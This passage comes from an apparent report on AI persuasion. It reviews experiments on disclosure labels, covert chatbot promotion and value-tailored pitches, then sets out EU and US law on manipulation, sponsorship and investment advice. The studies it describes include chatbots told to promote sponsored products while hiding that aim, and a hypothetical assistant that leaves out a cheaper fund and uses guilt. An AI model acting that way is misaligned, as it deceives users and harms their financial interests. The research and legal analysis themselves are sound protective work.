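The AI fundraiser is the clearest example of persuasion that is effective without being manipulative. If what it said about the charity was true, donors had a reason to give, and the results don't show that it exploited a weakness. The election chatbots are harder to classify, because their false claims led people into mistakes by an objective standard, but Mills's standard is hard to apply to a language model.

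The researchers also randomly assigned each model a candidate to support, so it would have argued just as readily for the rival. On Gorin's view, that is a failure to track reasons. A barrister also argues for whichever side hires her, yet few people would call all courtroom advocacy manipulation. The difference is that the jury knows her role and hears from the other side.

Sabour's assistants are the strongest evidence of manipulation, because they misled real people and concealed their aim. The assistant without psychological tactics did as much harm as the one with them, so most of the harm would remain under a rule against guilt, flattery and false urgency. Such a rule would stop message 4 and perhaps message 3, but not message 2.

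## Whether concealment adds power and disclosure removes it

If assistants like Sabour's mislead people by hiding their aim, disclosing that aim seems an obvious remedy. On the hidden-influence account, enough openness would even stop message 2 from being manipulation, but it is less certain that disclosure would stop anyone from choosing Fund B.

### Why disclosure might work

The usual explanation for why concealment might add power is persuasion knowledge, which Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe as consumers' familiarity with common marketing tactics and their assumptions about marketers' goals. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, proposed that people develop this knowledge and use it to cope with attempts to persuade them. It also shapes their opinions of the product and the seller. A shopper who knows that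 "only two left" is a sales tactic may ignore it, think of reasons to wait, or trust the shop less, while someone who doesn't recognise the tactic has no reason to do any of this.

Recognising a tactic doesn't always make people resist it. Someone who needs a tent may be glad to see an advertisement for one. But it should change how much weight they give the seller's praise. A user who learns about the commission knows that the assistant might have praised Fund B even if it were the worse fund.

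An assistant could disclose four different things:

1. The speaker is an AI.
2. Someone paid for the message.
3. The assistant tailored the message to this user.
4. The assistant used particular data, and a particular party gains if the user agrees.

A one-word badge is enough for the first or second. A full tailoring disclosure covers the third and fourth. In the fund case, it might read: "I wrote this around your worries about your daughter's tuition, and my owner earns €200 if you buy Fund B."

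### Telling people that the speaker is an AI

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a GPT-4o message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label changed this by only 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), although 94.6% of the people who saw the label believed it.

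Studies that ask people for their opinion of a message sometimes find that they rate it lower when they think an AI wrote it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were attributed to an AI than to a human. In Meguellati and colleagues' second advertising experiment, people who correctly recognised an advertisement as AI-made were 21.2 percentage points less likely to prefer it, though people still preferred the AI advertisements overall. But the experiment did not randomise recognition, so the advertisements that people recognised may have been the weaker ones.

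Labels might fail because people already know they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that represented a campaign for one of 60 policies. The chatbot moved people by 12.6 points with no label and by 13.1 points when a card beforehand and a banner throughout labelled the content as AI-generated. In every group, 98% to 99% of people knew they had talked to an AI. Almost 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

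This can't be the whole explanation. Only 31% of the readers in Gallegos's study who saw no label thought an AI had written the message, so the label told many people something new, yet it made no detectable difference. Perhaps readers don't much care who wrote a message if it consists mainly of facts and evidence, as these messages did.

### Telling people that someone paid

For *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), researchers built a chatbot that worked advertisements into its answers, choosing products by topic and by a profile it inferred from the conversation. In one case, it added a mention of the design software Canva to a teacher's cover letter. The 179 participants used a version with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled ones.

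At least two-thirds of the people who got advertisements noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were advertising. Some mistook the links for sources. When the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, people rated the version with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than the version without advertisements. Labelling the advertisements lowered people's trust, but about half of those in the labelled groups didn't notice the label. Only a handful clicked on it for details, while more asked the chatbot to stop advertising. The groups had only about 30 people each, and the study measured opinions of the chatbot, not purchases.

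*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured choices by asking 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a real catalogue. The readers expected to receive the book they picked. The researchers had designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. The detection score below is the share of the books each participant named as promoted that were in fact sponsored, averaged across participants. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

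| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

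The share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is about a sixth of the 34 points that active promotion added over neutral descriptions. The reported standard errors give a rough 95% interval from a drop of 12.5 points to a rise of 1, so the warning and labels may have removed as much as a third of the effect or none of it. The comparison is also weakened because the researchers ran the labelled and unlabelled versions a few weeks apart, with different recruits.

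The labels identified the sponsored books but didn't show how the chatbot treated the others. It often attached warnings to unsponsored books or described them flatly, and Salvi and colleagues found that these two behaviors predicted people's choices better than any form of praise did. In the fund case, a "Sponsored" badge on Fund B likewise wouldn't reveal that the assistant had left out Fund A.

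After the task, participants could keep their book or take a dollar. The researchers then told them which books were sponsored and let them choose again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three groups with active promotion, including the one that had seen labels all along. Some people in that group evidently learned something from the full explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

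### Telling people that a message was tailored

Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested warnings in three experiments with 666, 432 and 669 people. Participants, who scored either high or low on openness to experience, rated real political advertisements, some of which suited their personality. Half of those came with a pop-up warning, which in the later experiments said that the advertisement appeared to be "written in a style tailored to appeal to you".

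On a five-point scale of persuasiveness, the advertisements that suited people beat the others by 0.22, 0.15 and 0.17 points in the three experiments. A pop-up warning lowered ratings by 0.03, 0.03 and 0.06 points. Carrella and colleagues call this practically zero because it lies within 0.126 points of zero, a margin set by statistical convention. But that margin is wide compared with the advantage itself. In the second experiment, a warning could have removed more than four-fifths of the advantage and still counted as having no practical effect. In the third, the warning removed more than a third of the advantage, on the best estimate. The experiments show that much of the advantage remained despite the warning, but they do not rule out a modest benefit from it.

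The pop-up may also have worked partly as a recommendation, since a shop might use "tailored to appeal to you" as a selling point. Participants knew the information came from questionnaires they had filled in. A user might react differently if they learned that an assistant had used their private worries.

People can notice tailoring without being warned about it and still respond to it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 Americans with investing experience ranked three anonymous drug-company stocks. They then talked with an AI that argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, and ranked the stocks again. For half of them, the AI framed its arguments around their values and circumstances, while the recommendation and the evidence stayed the same. These participants noticed the tailoring, rating it 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.4 in the other half.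 Yet 59% of them changed their ranking, compared with 35% of the others, and they moved further towards the AI's ranking. They also said the AI had influenced them more, but didn't rate it as more trustworthy or correct.

This is unusually direct evidence that value-matched framing can affect an investment decision, whereas the large political experiments found little benefit from using personal data. However, participants' ratings of how likely they were to invest in each stock moved towards the AI's view by about the same amount with or without tailoring. A change in how people rank three similar stocks may not have much effect on where they put their money.

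### Telling people about the data and the purpose

*Sensed but Not Told* tested persuasion that uses data people can't easily control. Twenty-four people each had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions, while a virtual-reality headset recorded their heart rate and pupil size. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received these readings and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Before participants knew this, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive with the readings than without them on a seven-point scale (3.75 against 2.33). After the researchers told them, the gap fell to 0.33 points.

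Disclosure seems to have removed about three-quarters of the advantage in ratings, but it always came in the second half of the session, because participants couldn't go back to being unaware. Tiredness or familiarity with the chatbot could have contributed. People also moved towards the chatbot's view more often with sensing (53% of conversations) than without it (26%). The researchers found no clear sign that disclosure reduced this difference, but with so few participants, they could easily have missed a reduction. Telling a random half of the participants at the start would separate the effect of disclosure from that of order.

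There is better evidence that disclosing a chatbot's purpose makes it less persuasive. A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the AI label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method, and an order not to reveal its goal. Their opinions changed by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. They also mentally argued back more, as the persuasion knowledge model predicts, and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure mattered. Reading that a chatbot has orders to hide its goal would make most people wary, and a company writing its own disclosure would probably word it more gently.

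A general warning may do nearly as well. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Before talking with a chatbot, some participants read that AI models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present one side of an issue. The warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, also telling some participants which side the chatbot would argue made no detectable difference. The warnings didn't significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI as a whole.

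Warnings may have worked better in politics than in the bookshop because many people in the political experiments had a view to defend, while someone choosing a novel may have had none. Another possible reason is that the sponsored books were selected at random, so they were as good on average as the rest, and a shopper lost little by accepting one. Fund B is worse than Fund A, so a user who learns about the commission has more reason to resist than the shopper did, provided they know there is a better fund to look for.

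### Eight weeks of hidden argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 Americans, who first spent four weeks using an assistant the researchers had built. For the next eight weeks, some participants' assistant secretly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants used an ordinary assistant. At the end, some of this second group had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

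The eight weeks of hidden argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. The two groups received very different amounts of persuasion, so this gap doesn't show that concealment weakens persuasion. Forty percent of the people with the secretly instructed assistant never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. When it did come up, the sentences naming it totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas a hidden mention might have been weeks old when they measured attitudes.

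Lower exposure explains part of the difference. Assignment to the hidden arguments raised the share of people who encountered at least one by 51 percentage points. If each of those additional people had been persuaded as much as people were in the open conversation, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36 ≈ 0.18 standard deviations. The actual effect was less than a fifth of that, so the hidden arguments must also have been less persuasive when people encountered them. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings received more than twice as many hidden arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

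Another test by Velez and colleagues points to exposure. Before the main experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had secret instructions to present the topic favourably to some people and even-handedly to others. The hidden slant moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight-week main experiment. The topic was different, but concealment didn't prevent the assistant from persuading people who discussed the subject at length.

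To isolate the effect of concealment, researchers have to keep the chatbot the same and vary only what people know about it. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did this, hiding the chatbot's purpose roughly doubled its effect, from 6.3 points to 12.6. But concealing its purpose over time limits what a system can say. When Salvi and colleagues told their chatbot to hide its promotion, it stopped using some of its most effective techniques and sold fewer sponsored books. Even the restrained arguments for and against basic income made users slightly more likely to see the assistant as biased, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

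Openness doesn't prevent persuasion either. People in the open conversation about basic income could easily tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and it still changed their views ten times as much as the hidden arguments did.

The small effect over the eight weeks should not reassure the user in the fund case. A political persuader has to wait for the user to raise a relevant subject, and only 1.8% of conversations on the platform were about economic problems. A user who asks where to put €20,000 has already raised the subject, so the assistant can make its full case for Fund B immediately.

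### The right to know and the choice

A disclosure can respect a person's right to know without changing what the person does. A patient is entitled to learn that the surgeon earns more by operating, even if the patient then has the operation. Likewise, nobody has hidden the owner's interest from a user who hears about the commission and still buys Fund B, but that user loses as much money as one who was never told.

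A warning that halves persuasion doesn't necessarily protect people's money overall, because it may weaken good advice as well as bad. In Greubel and colleagues' experiment, promoting the better index fund raised the share of users choosing it by about 20 points, and promoting the worse one lowered that share by about 30. If a warning halved both effects, then out of every 100 users, 15 more would choose the better fund when the assistant promoted the worse one, but 10 fewer would choose it when the assistant promoted the better one. The warning would then help on balance only if more than 40% of the advice promoted the worse fund.

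Disclosing the commission avoids most of this problem, because an assistant that earns nothing from either fund has no commission to disclose. Orchinik and Rand found that specific information added nothing, but their experiments didn't test this advantage. Every chatbot had instructions to persuade, so participants never had to distinguish a biased adviser from an honest one.

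## What the law now requires

Hiding the €200 commission on Fund B is probably illegal in both the European Union and the United States. Neither has a general law against appealing to a user's thrift or love of their children. Whether the rest of messages 2, 3 and 4 is legal therefore depends mostly on older rules about sellers who mislead customers, and on the product being an investment.

### The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation

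Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans a short list of AI practices, and Article 5(1)(a) deals with manipulation. The European Commission explained how it reads the article in guidelines published in February 2025. The ban applies only when a case meets four conditions at once:

1. A company places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
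3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act doesn't define the three kinds of technique, but the Commission describes them. Subliminal techniques influence people outside their awareness, such as through images flashed too quickly to notice. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. Manipulative techniques undermine a person's free choice, typically by exploiting biases or vulnerabilities. The Commission's examples include a system that tailors highly persuasive messages to someone's personal data until they suffer significant harm, so value-matching can fall under the ban. The ban can also cover influence that people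 notice but can't resist, so an obvious guilt trip isn't automatically exempt.

Manipulation can break the law even if nobody intended it. The guidelines cover a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback, so a company couldn't defend message 4 by saying that no employee wrote it. But if the manipulation is incidental, a provider that took suitable precautions is not in breach.

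On the third condition, the guidelines say an informed decision requires knowledge of the available options and their risks and benefits. Message 2 withholds an option. Authorities would normally ask how a technique affects an average member of the group it targets, but they may look at a specific individual when the manipulation is highly personalised. This exception is sensible because a message written for one person has no average reader. The effect must still be more than minor. A tailoring gain of 0.43 points out of 100, as in the British political study, would be hard to call appreciable. The hidden aims in Sabour's experiment would be a much stronger case because they sharply increased harmful financial choices.

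Most commercial cases are likely to fail on the requirement of significant harm. Under the guidelines, authorities should weigh how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and how long it lasts. A loss of €7,900 is large compared with a €20,000 stake, takes 20 years to build up, and could be repeated across a million users. But Fund B is a legal product that more than doubles the user's money, whereas the Commission's example of financial harm is a chatbot offering fraudulent products. The guidelines also recommend reading the bans narrowly because the fines are so high, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Message 2 probably falls outside the ban, though a regulator could argue the opposite.

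Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A regulator has to show distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not that the system impaired an informed decision. Extreme poverty counts as such a situation, and over-indebtedness or temporary unemployment may. Loneliness doesn't, because anyone can experience it, although exploiting it may come under Article 5(1)(a). Devotion to one's children isn't a listed vulnerability either. Article 5(1)(b) would apply much more clearly to an assistant that used an older person's reduced cognitive capacity to sell a deceptive investment. The airline customer in Jiang's tests, whom a model steered from a $420 refund to a $150 voucher, might qualify as economically vulnerable, but a loss of $270 would rarely count as significant harm.

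Nobody yet knows how courts will read these conditions. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but authorities could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (May 2026) records that most member states saw no need to change the list of bans and had too little practical experience to judge it. The guidelines are non-binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*.

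### How the guidelines treat persuasion and advertising

The Commission contrasts manipulation with "lawful persuasion", which may appeal to emotions as well as reason. A lawful persuader is open about the system's objectives, gives relevant and accurate information, and leaves people able to evaluate it. Manipulation is covert "in most cases" and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. The Commission's distinction draws on both the hidden-influence account and the conflict-of-interest view without committing to either. Message 1 fits the description of lawful persuasion, but Message 2 doesn't because it hides both the assistant's objective and the better fund. Even so, Message 2 isn't illegal without significant harm.

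*Recital 29* in the Act's preamble says that common and legitimate practices such as advertising should not "in themselves" count as harmful manipulation if they comply with the applicable law. The guidelines add that personalising an advertisement to a user's preferences isn't inherently manipulative. They give the counterexample of a system that secretly infers shoppers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy, which is close to the case of the invented company MoodX.

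The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that complying with data protection law and the EU's platform rules can help a company show that it complies with these two bans. So whether ordinary advertising is allowed under the AI Act depends largely on other laws.

### The duty to disclose an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The duty doesn't apply where this is already obvious. Companies that ignore the transparency rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports.

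This date caused some confusion because the EU postponed other parts of the Act at the last moment. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 moved the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 but didn't postpone the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot. Older generative systems got a short extension on a separate duty, to mark their output as artificial. EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus* gives that deadline as 2 December 2026, which has now passed.

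An assistant could satisfy Article 50 by saying "I'm an AI" and then send message 2. Article 50(1) doesn't require it to disclose who pays its owner or that it built the message around the user's children. In the experiments on labels, telling people that an AI was speaking had no detectable effect on how much they were persuaded.

### Unfair commercial practices

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, covers more AI persuasion than the AI Act does. It applies to everything a trader does to sell to consumers, before, during and after the sale. It also applies to traders outside the EU who target consumers inside it, according to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) proposal, which calls the directive a "general safety net". Unlike the AI Act, it has no threshold of significant harm.

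The directive prohibits practices that mislead consumers, either by what they state or by omitting material information that the average consumer needs, in the context, to make an informed decision. Concealing a commercial purpose that isn't apparent from the context counts as such an omission. The directive also prohibits aggressive practices, which significantly impair the consumer's freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence. A general clause prohibits practices that fall below professional diligence and distort consumers' decisions. An annex lists practices that are always unfair, including paid placement in search results without clear disclosure.

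The first three tests require a likely effect on the consumer's decision, but not proof that a particular person bought something as a result. True statements offer limited protection, because accurate information can mislead when its presentation distorts the decision. The Commission's AI Act guidelines cite the EU's Court of Justice on this point.

The hidden commission in message 2 is the easiest part to challenge, because the user can't tell that advice in the assistant's own voice is also a sales pitch. The missing fund is harder to challenge, because the directive creates no general duty for a shop to advertise its rivals. But what a consumer needs to know depends on the context, so a court could hold an adviser to a higher standard than a poster, much as under Grice's rule.

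Message 3 falls under an exception for exaggerated statements that nobody is meant to take literally. Message 4 might count as undue influence, which is exploiting a position of power to pressure a consumer in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. Knowing what makes a user feel guilty is a kind of power. It is doubtful that one reproachful message limits the user's ability to decide enough to qualify, but a month of them would make a stronger case.

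### Rules for platforms and political advertising

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. Article 25 forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users. Article 26 forbids them from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses special categories of personal data, such as data about health, religion or politics, even if the user consents.

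Neither rule fits a chatbot well. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores information at its users' request and disseminates it to the public, but a chatbot answers one person in private. A chatbot's search function might count as a search engine, and the largest search engines must assess the risks they pose to society, but Articles 25 and 26 bind only platforms. The ban would therefore apply if Instagram chose an advertisement because of a user's conversation with Meta AI about their faith, but it might not apply if a standalone chatbot put the same advertisement below its answer.

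Even for platforms, Article 25 applies less broadly than its wording suggests. It excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or data protection law already covers, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains.

The EU's 2024 regulation on political advertising is broader in one respect, because it isn't limited to platforms. Since October 2025, political advertisements have had to carry a label and state who paid for them and whether they were targeted. A campaign may use personal data to target people online only if the data came from those people and they explicitly consented to this use. Campaigns may not use profiling based on special categories of personal data at all, or target anyone who is at least a year under voting age.

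A chatbot that a campaign paid for, like the one in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, would probably count as political advertising. A general assistant that developed a political slant in training, with no campaign involved, would be much harder to fit within that definition.

### Whether thrift is a philosophical belief

These bans on sensitive profiling rely on a list in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which includes "political opinions" and "religious or philosophical beliefs". The GDPR doesn't define a philosophical belief. In *Campbell and Cosans*, a 1982 case about corporal punishment in schools, the European Court of Human Rights said that protected convictions must have a certain cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance.

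British employment tribunals have used a similar test in discrimination cases. In 2019, one rejected vegetarianism as a philosophical belief, partly because people give up meat for many different reasons. Another accepted ethical veganism in 2020. These decisions don't bind data protection authorities, but they show that the status of "I'm vegetarian", which OpenAI uses as an example of a personal preference, could be uncertain.

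Thrift would almost certainly fail the test. A sense of duty to one's family probably would too, unless the assistant recorded it as a religious duty.

Data can be sensitive even when they reveal a belief the user never stated. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that it is enough if the information can be deduced. The case concerned a Lithuanian declaration of interests that named an official's partner, from which readers could infer the official's sexual orientation. A year later, in a case against Meta, the court added that the restriction applies whether or not the company set out to obtain the information, and whether or not the information is correct, so it still applies when a company wrongly infers someone's faith.

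Values that correlate with politics are difficult to classify. Crabtree's chatbot, for example, worked from people's scores on moral concerns such as purity, which tends to matter more to American conservatives than to liberals. A full set of scores might reveal a political opinion. But shopping habits and postcodes also predict votes to some extent, and if every correlated fact counted, nearly all personal data would be special category data. Whether a profile counts probably depends on how reliably it points to a particular opinion and what the company does with it. An advertiser would have a better argument that the purity score doesn't count if it used the score to sell soap than if it used it to promote a candidate.

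Values outside the special categories still count as personal data. The company needs a legal basis for using them, and users have the right to object to profiling for direct marketing. If the user in the fund case objected, the owner would have to stop using that user's thrift to market Fund B to them.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It is not yet law, because the European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text. The rules would apply 12 months after entering into force. The proposal would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would also let the Commission fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases.

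Several changes would matter for chatbots. Article 10 would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces to every trader with an online interface, and Article 12 would extend the ban on advertising profiled on sensitive data in roughly the same way. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the recognition that personal circumstances, not just age or disability, can make someone vulnerable. They also note that continuing to use a service would explicitly count as a consumer decision, so the rules would cover an assistant that manipulated people into staying.

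The proposal leaves room for value-matching. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's impact assessment favoured a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 doesn't contain one. An advertiser could still build a pitch on a parent's anxiety, as long as the profile included nothing from the GDPR's list and the pitch broke no other rule.

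Article 26 comes closest to the conflict-of-interest view. It covers AI agents that conclude contracts for consumers, who could normally let the agents buy without asking. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an agent whose provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest, would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation every time. Legal 500 likens this to a duty of loyalty "written as a product specification", but the rule only requires the agent to disclose and ask, so a conflicted agent could still propose the worse product. Article 26 also excludes financial services, so it wouldn't apply to Fund B.

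Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal still leaves users with too much responsibility. Article 26 gives this criticism some support, because confirming a purchase does little for a user who doesn't know about the alternatives.

### The FTC and the states

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 5. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on the FTC Act's ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under its 1983 policy statement, a representation or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. When a seller targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react.

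Unfairness is a separate test, which Congress wrote into the Act in 1994. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Small losses to many people can add up to substantial injury. A company that used message 4 to sell Fund B would argue that the injury is avoidable because users can close the window and look up other funds.

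A hidden commission is easier to challenge as deception. The FTC has long required endorsers to disclose payments that would affect how people see their recommendations. In 2023 its staff applied the same idea to chatbots, writing that people should know when an AI product's answer steers them towards something because of a commercial relationship. The guidance isn't binding, but it is based on established law.

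The FTC has been investigating AI companies, though not mainly over persuasion. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they run companion chatbots, including how they make money from users' engagement. It also asked how they test for and limit harm, especially to children and teenagers, and how they use or share personal information from conversations. The answers about personal information could show whether companies use what people confide to sell them things.

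Since 2019, California law has forbidden using a bot to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message, when the purpose is to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. Clearly disclosing that the speaker is a bot is enough to avoid liability. Selling any product through an assistant that everyone knows is an AI therefore carries little risk under this law.

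Newer state laws mostly concern companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a human and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. California's, in force since January 2026, has similar rules and lets injured users sue. A Maine law requires businesses to disclose a chatbot that might pass for a human.

A 2025 Utah law requires mental health chatbots to label advertisements and disclose sponsorship. It also forbids suppliers from using what a person types to decide which product to advertise or how to present the advertisement. This nearly bans value-matched advertising, but only for mental health chatbots in Utah.

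### Free speech

Extending Utah's rule to every chatbot would raise a constitutional problem. American courts protect truthful advertising, though less strongly than political speech, but they don't protect misleading advertising. In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Supreme Court held that a restriction on truthful advertising for a lawful product must directly advance a substantial government interest and go no further than necessary.

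*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) is the most awkward precedent for anyone who wants to restrict tailoring. Vermont had barred drug companies from tailoring sales pitches to doctors using records of what each doctor prescribed, unless the doctor agreed. The Supreme Court struck the law down, partly because it singled out marketing while letting others use the same records. Vermont couldn't justify the law by arguing that the pitches were too persuasive. A law that let AI assistants use a person's values for everything except selling would meet the same objection about singling out marketing. The Court indicated that a broader privacy law, which allowed the data to be shared only in a few well-justified circumstances, would be a different case.

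Courts more readily uphold laws that require sellers to disclose plain facts, especially to prevent deception. A rule that an assistant must state its commission is therefore more likely to survive a court challenge than a rule about which feelings it may appeal to.

Political speech gets the strongest protection. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a statement doesn't lose protection merely because it is false, so a legislature would struggle to ban the election chatbots in Lin's experiments, even for their inaccurate claims. It is less clear whether a chatbot's output counts as anyone's speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech.

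European law also protects commercial expression, but courts there generally leave governments more room to restrict it.

### Stricter rules for investment advice

Matching an investment pitch to a client's values can turn it into regulated advice in the EU. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, a recommendation of a particular fund counts as investment advice if the firm presents it as suitable for the client or bases it on their circumstances. Recommending a fund with the line "You want to build something for your children" meets this test. The firm then generally needs authorisation. It must also check that the investment suits the client and consider whether an equivalent product would meet the client's needs, taking cost into account. An adviser that calls itself independent may not keep commissions from fund companies.

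American law treats impersonal investment advice differently from advice tailored to a client. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed an unregistered publisher to sell investment newsletters because the advice was impersonal. Advisers who tailor their recommendations to a client normally owe that client a fiduciary duty, which includes full and fair disclosure of conflicts of interest. Brokers, who earn commissions on sales, must act in a retail customer's best interest when they make a recommendation. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed a stricter rule requiring firms to eliminate or neutralise conflicts in software that predicts or guides investors' behaviour, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

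Whether an AI company is legally an adviser or a broker would depend on the details of its business. A company would surely argue that its assistant provides only general information, but that argument is weak if the assistant names a fund, cites the user's children and earns the company €200 from the sale.

### The four messages

The table gives the likely result for each message if the assistant answers in its own voice and its owner earns a commission only on Fund B. These are estimates, since no court has decided such a case.

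| Message | AI Act ban | EU and US consumer law, commission hidden | EU and US consumer law, commission disclosed | Investment advice rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fee comparison | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful if the firm is authorised |
| 2: Fund A left out | Probably escapes | Probably illegal | Probably escapes | Probably illegal |
| 3: "good parents" | Escapes | Probably illegal | Escapes | Probably illegal |
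| 4: guilt | Probably escapes | Probably illegal | Arguable in the EU, probably escapes in the US | Probably illegal |

Messages 2, 3 and 4 are probably illegal under general consumer law because the assistant hides the commission, not because of how they use the user's values. If the assistant disclosed the commission, message 3 would be ordinary exaggeration and message 2 would be a one-sided pitch from an openly paid seller. An EU court might still object that message 2 leaves out information the user needed, particularly if the assistant continued to present itself as an adviser. Clearly labelling the message as an advertisement, or the assistant as a sponsored agent, would reduce the legal risk further.

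Because the investment rules require a recommendation to suit the client, they cover cases that the general rules miss. Most products have no such rules. If the seller were offering an overpriced tent instead of Fund B and disclosed its commission, it could probably send messages 2 and 3 legally to any thrifty parent in Europe or America.

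## Which constraints should bind commercial AI that adapts to values

Where the law lets an openly paid seller send message 2, only the AI company's own rules or new legal rules can protect the buyer further. Ideally, a rule would block message 2, allow message 1, and let someone outside the company check whether the company follows it.

### What the companies promise

Shortly before the first ads appeared in ChatGPT, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) to keep ads labelled and separate from answers, to let users turn personalisation off, and not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Its central promise, which it calls "answer independence", is that ads don't influence what the chatbot tells people.

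Other promises are in OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version barred models from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal, and neither users nor business customers could lift that rule (OpenAI, 2025). In one example, a user on the free plan is short of money, needs quick coding hints and is curious about upgrading. The model should compare both plans and point out that the free one may be enough. Message 1 is roughly the same answer, with Fund A in place of the free plan. Another rule barred models from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, for example by concealing relevant facts, as message 2 does.

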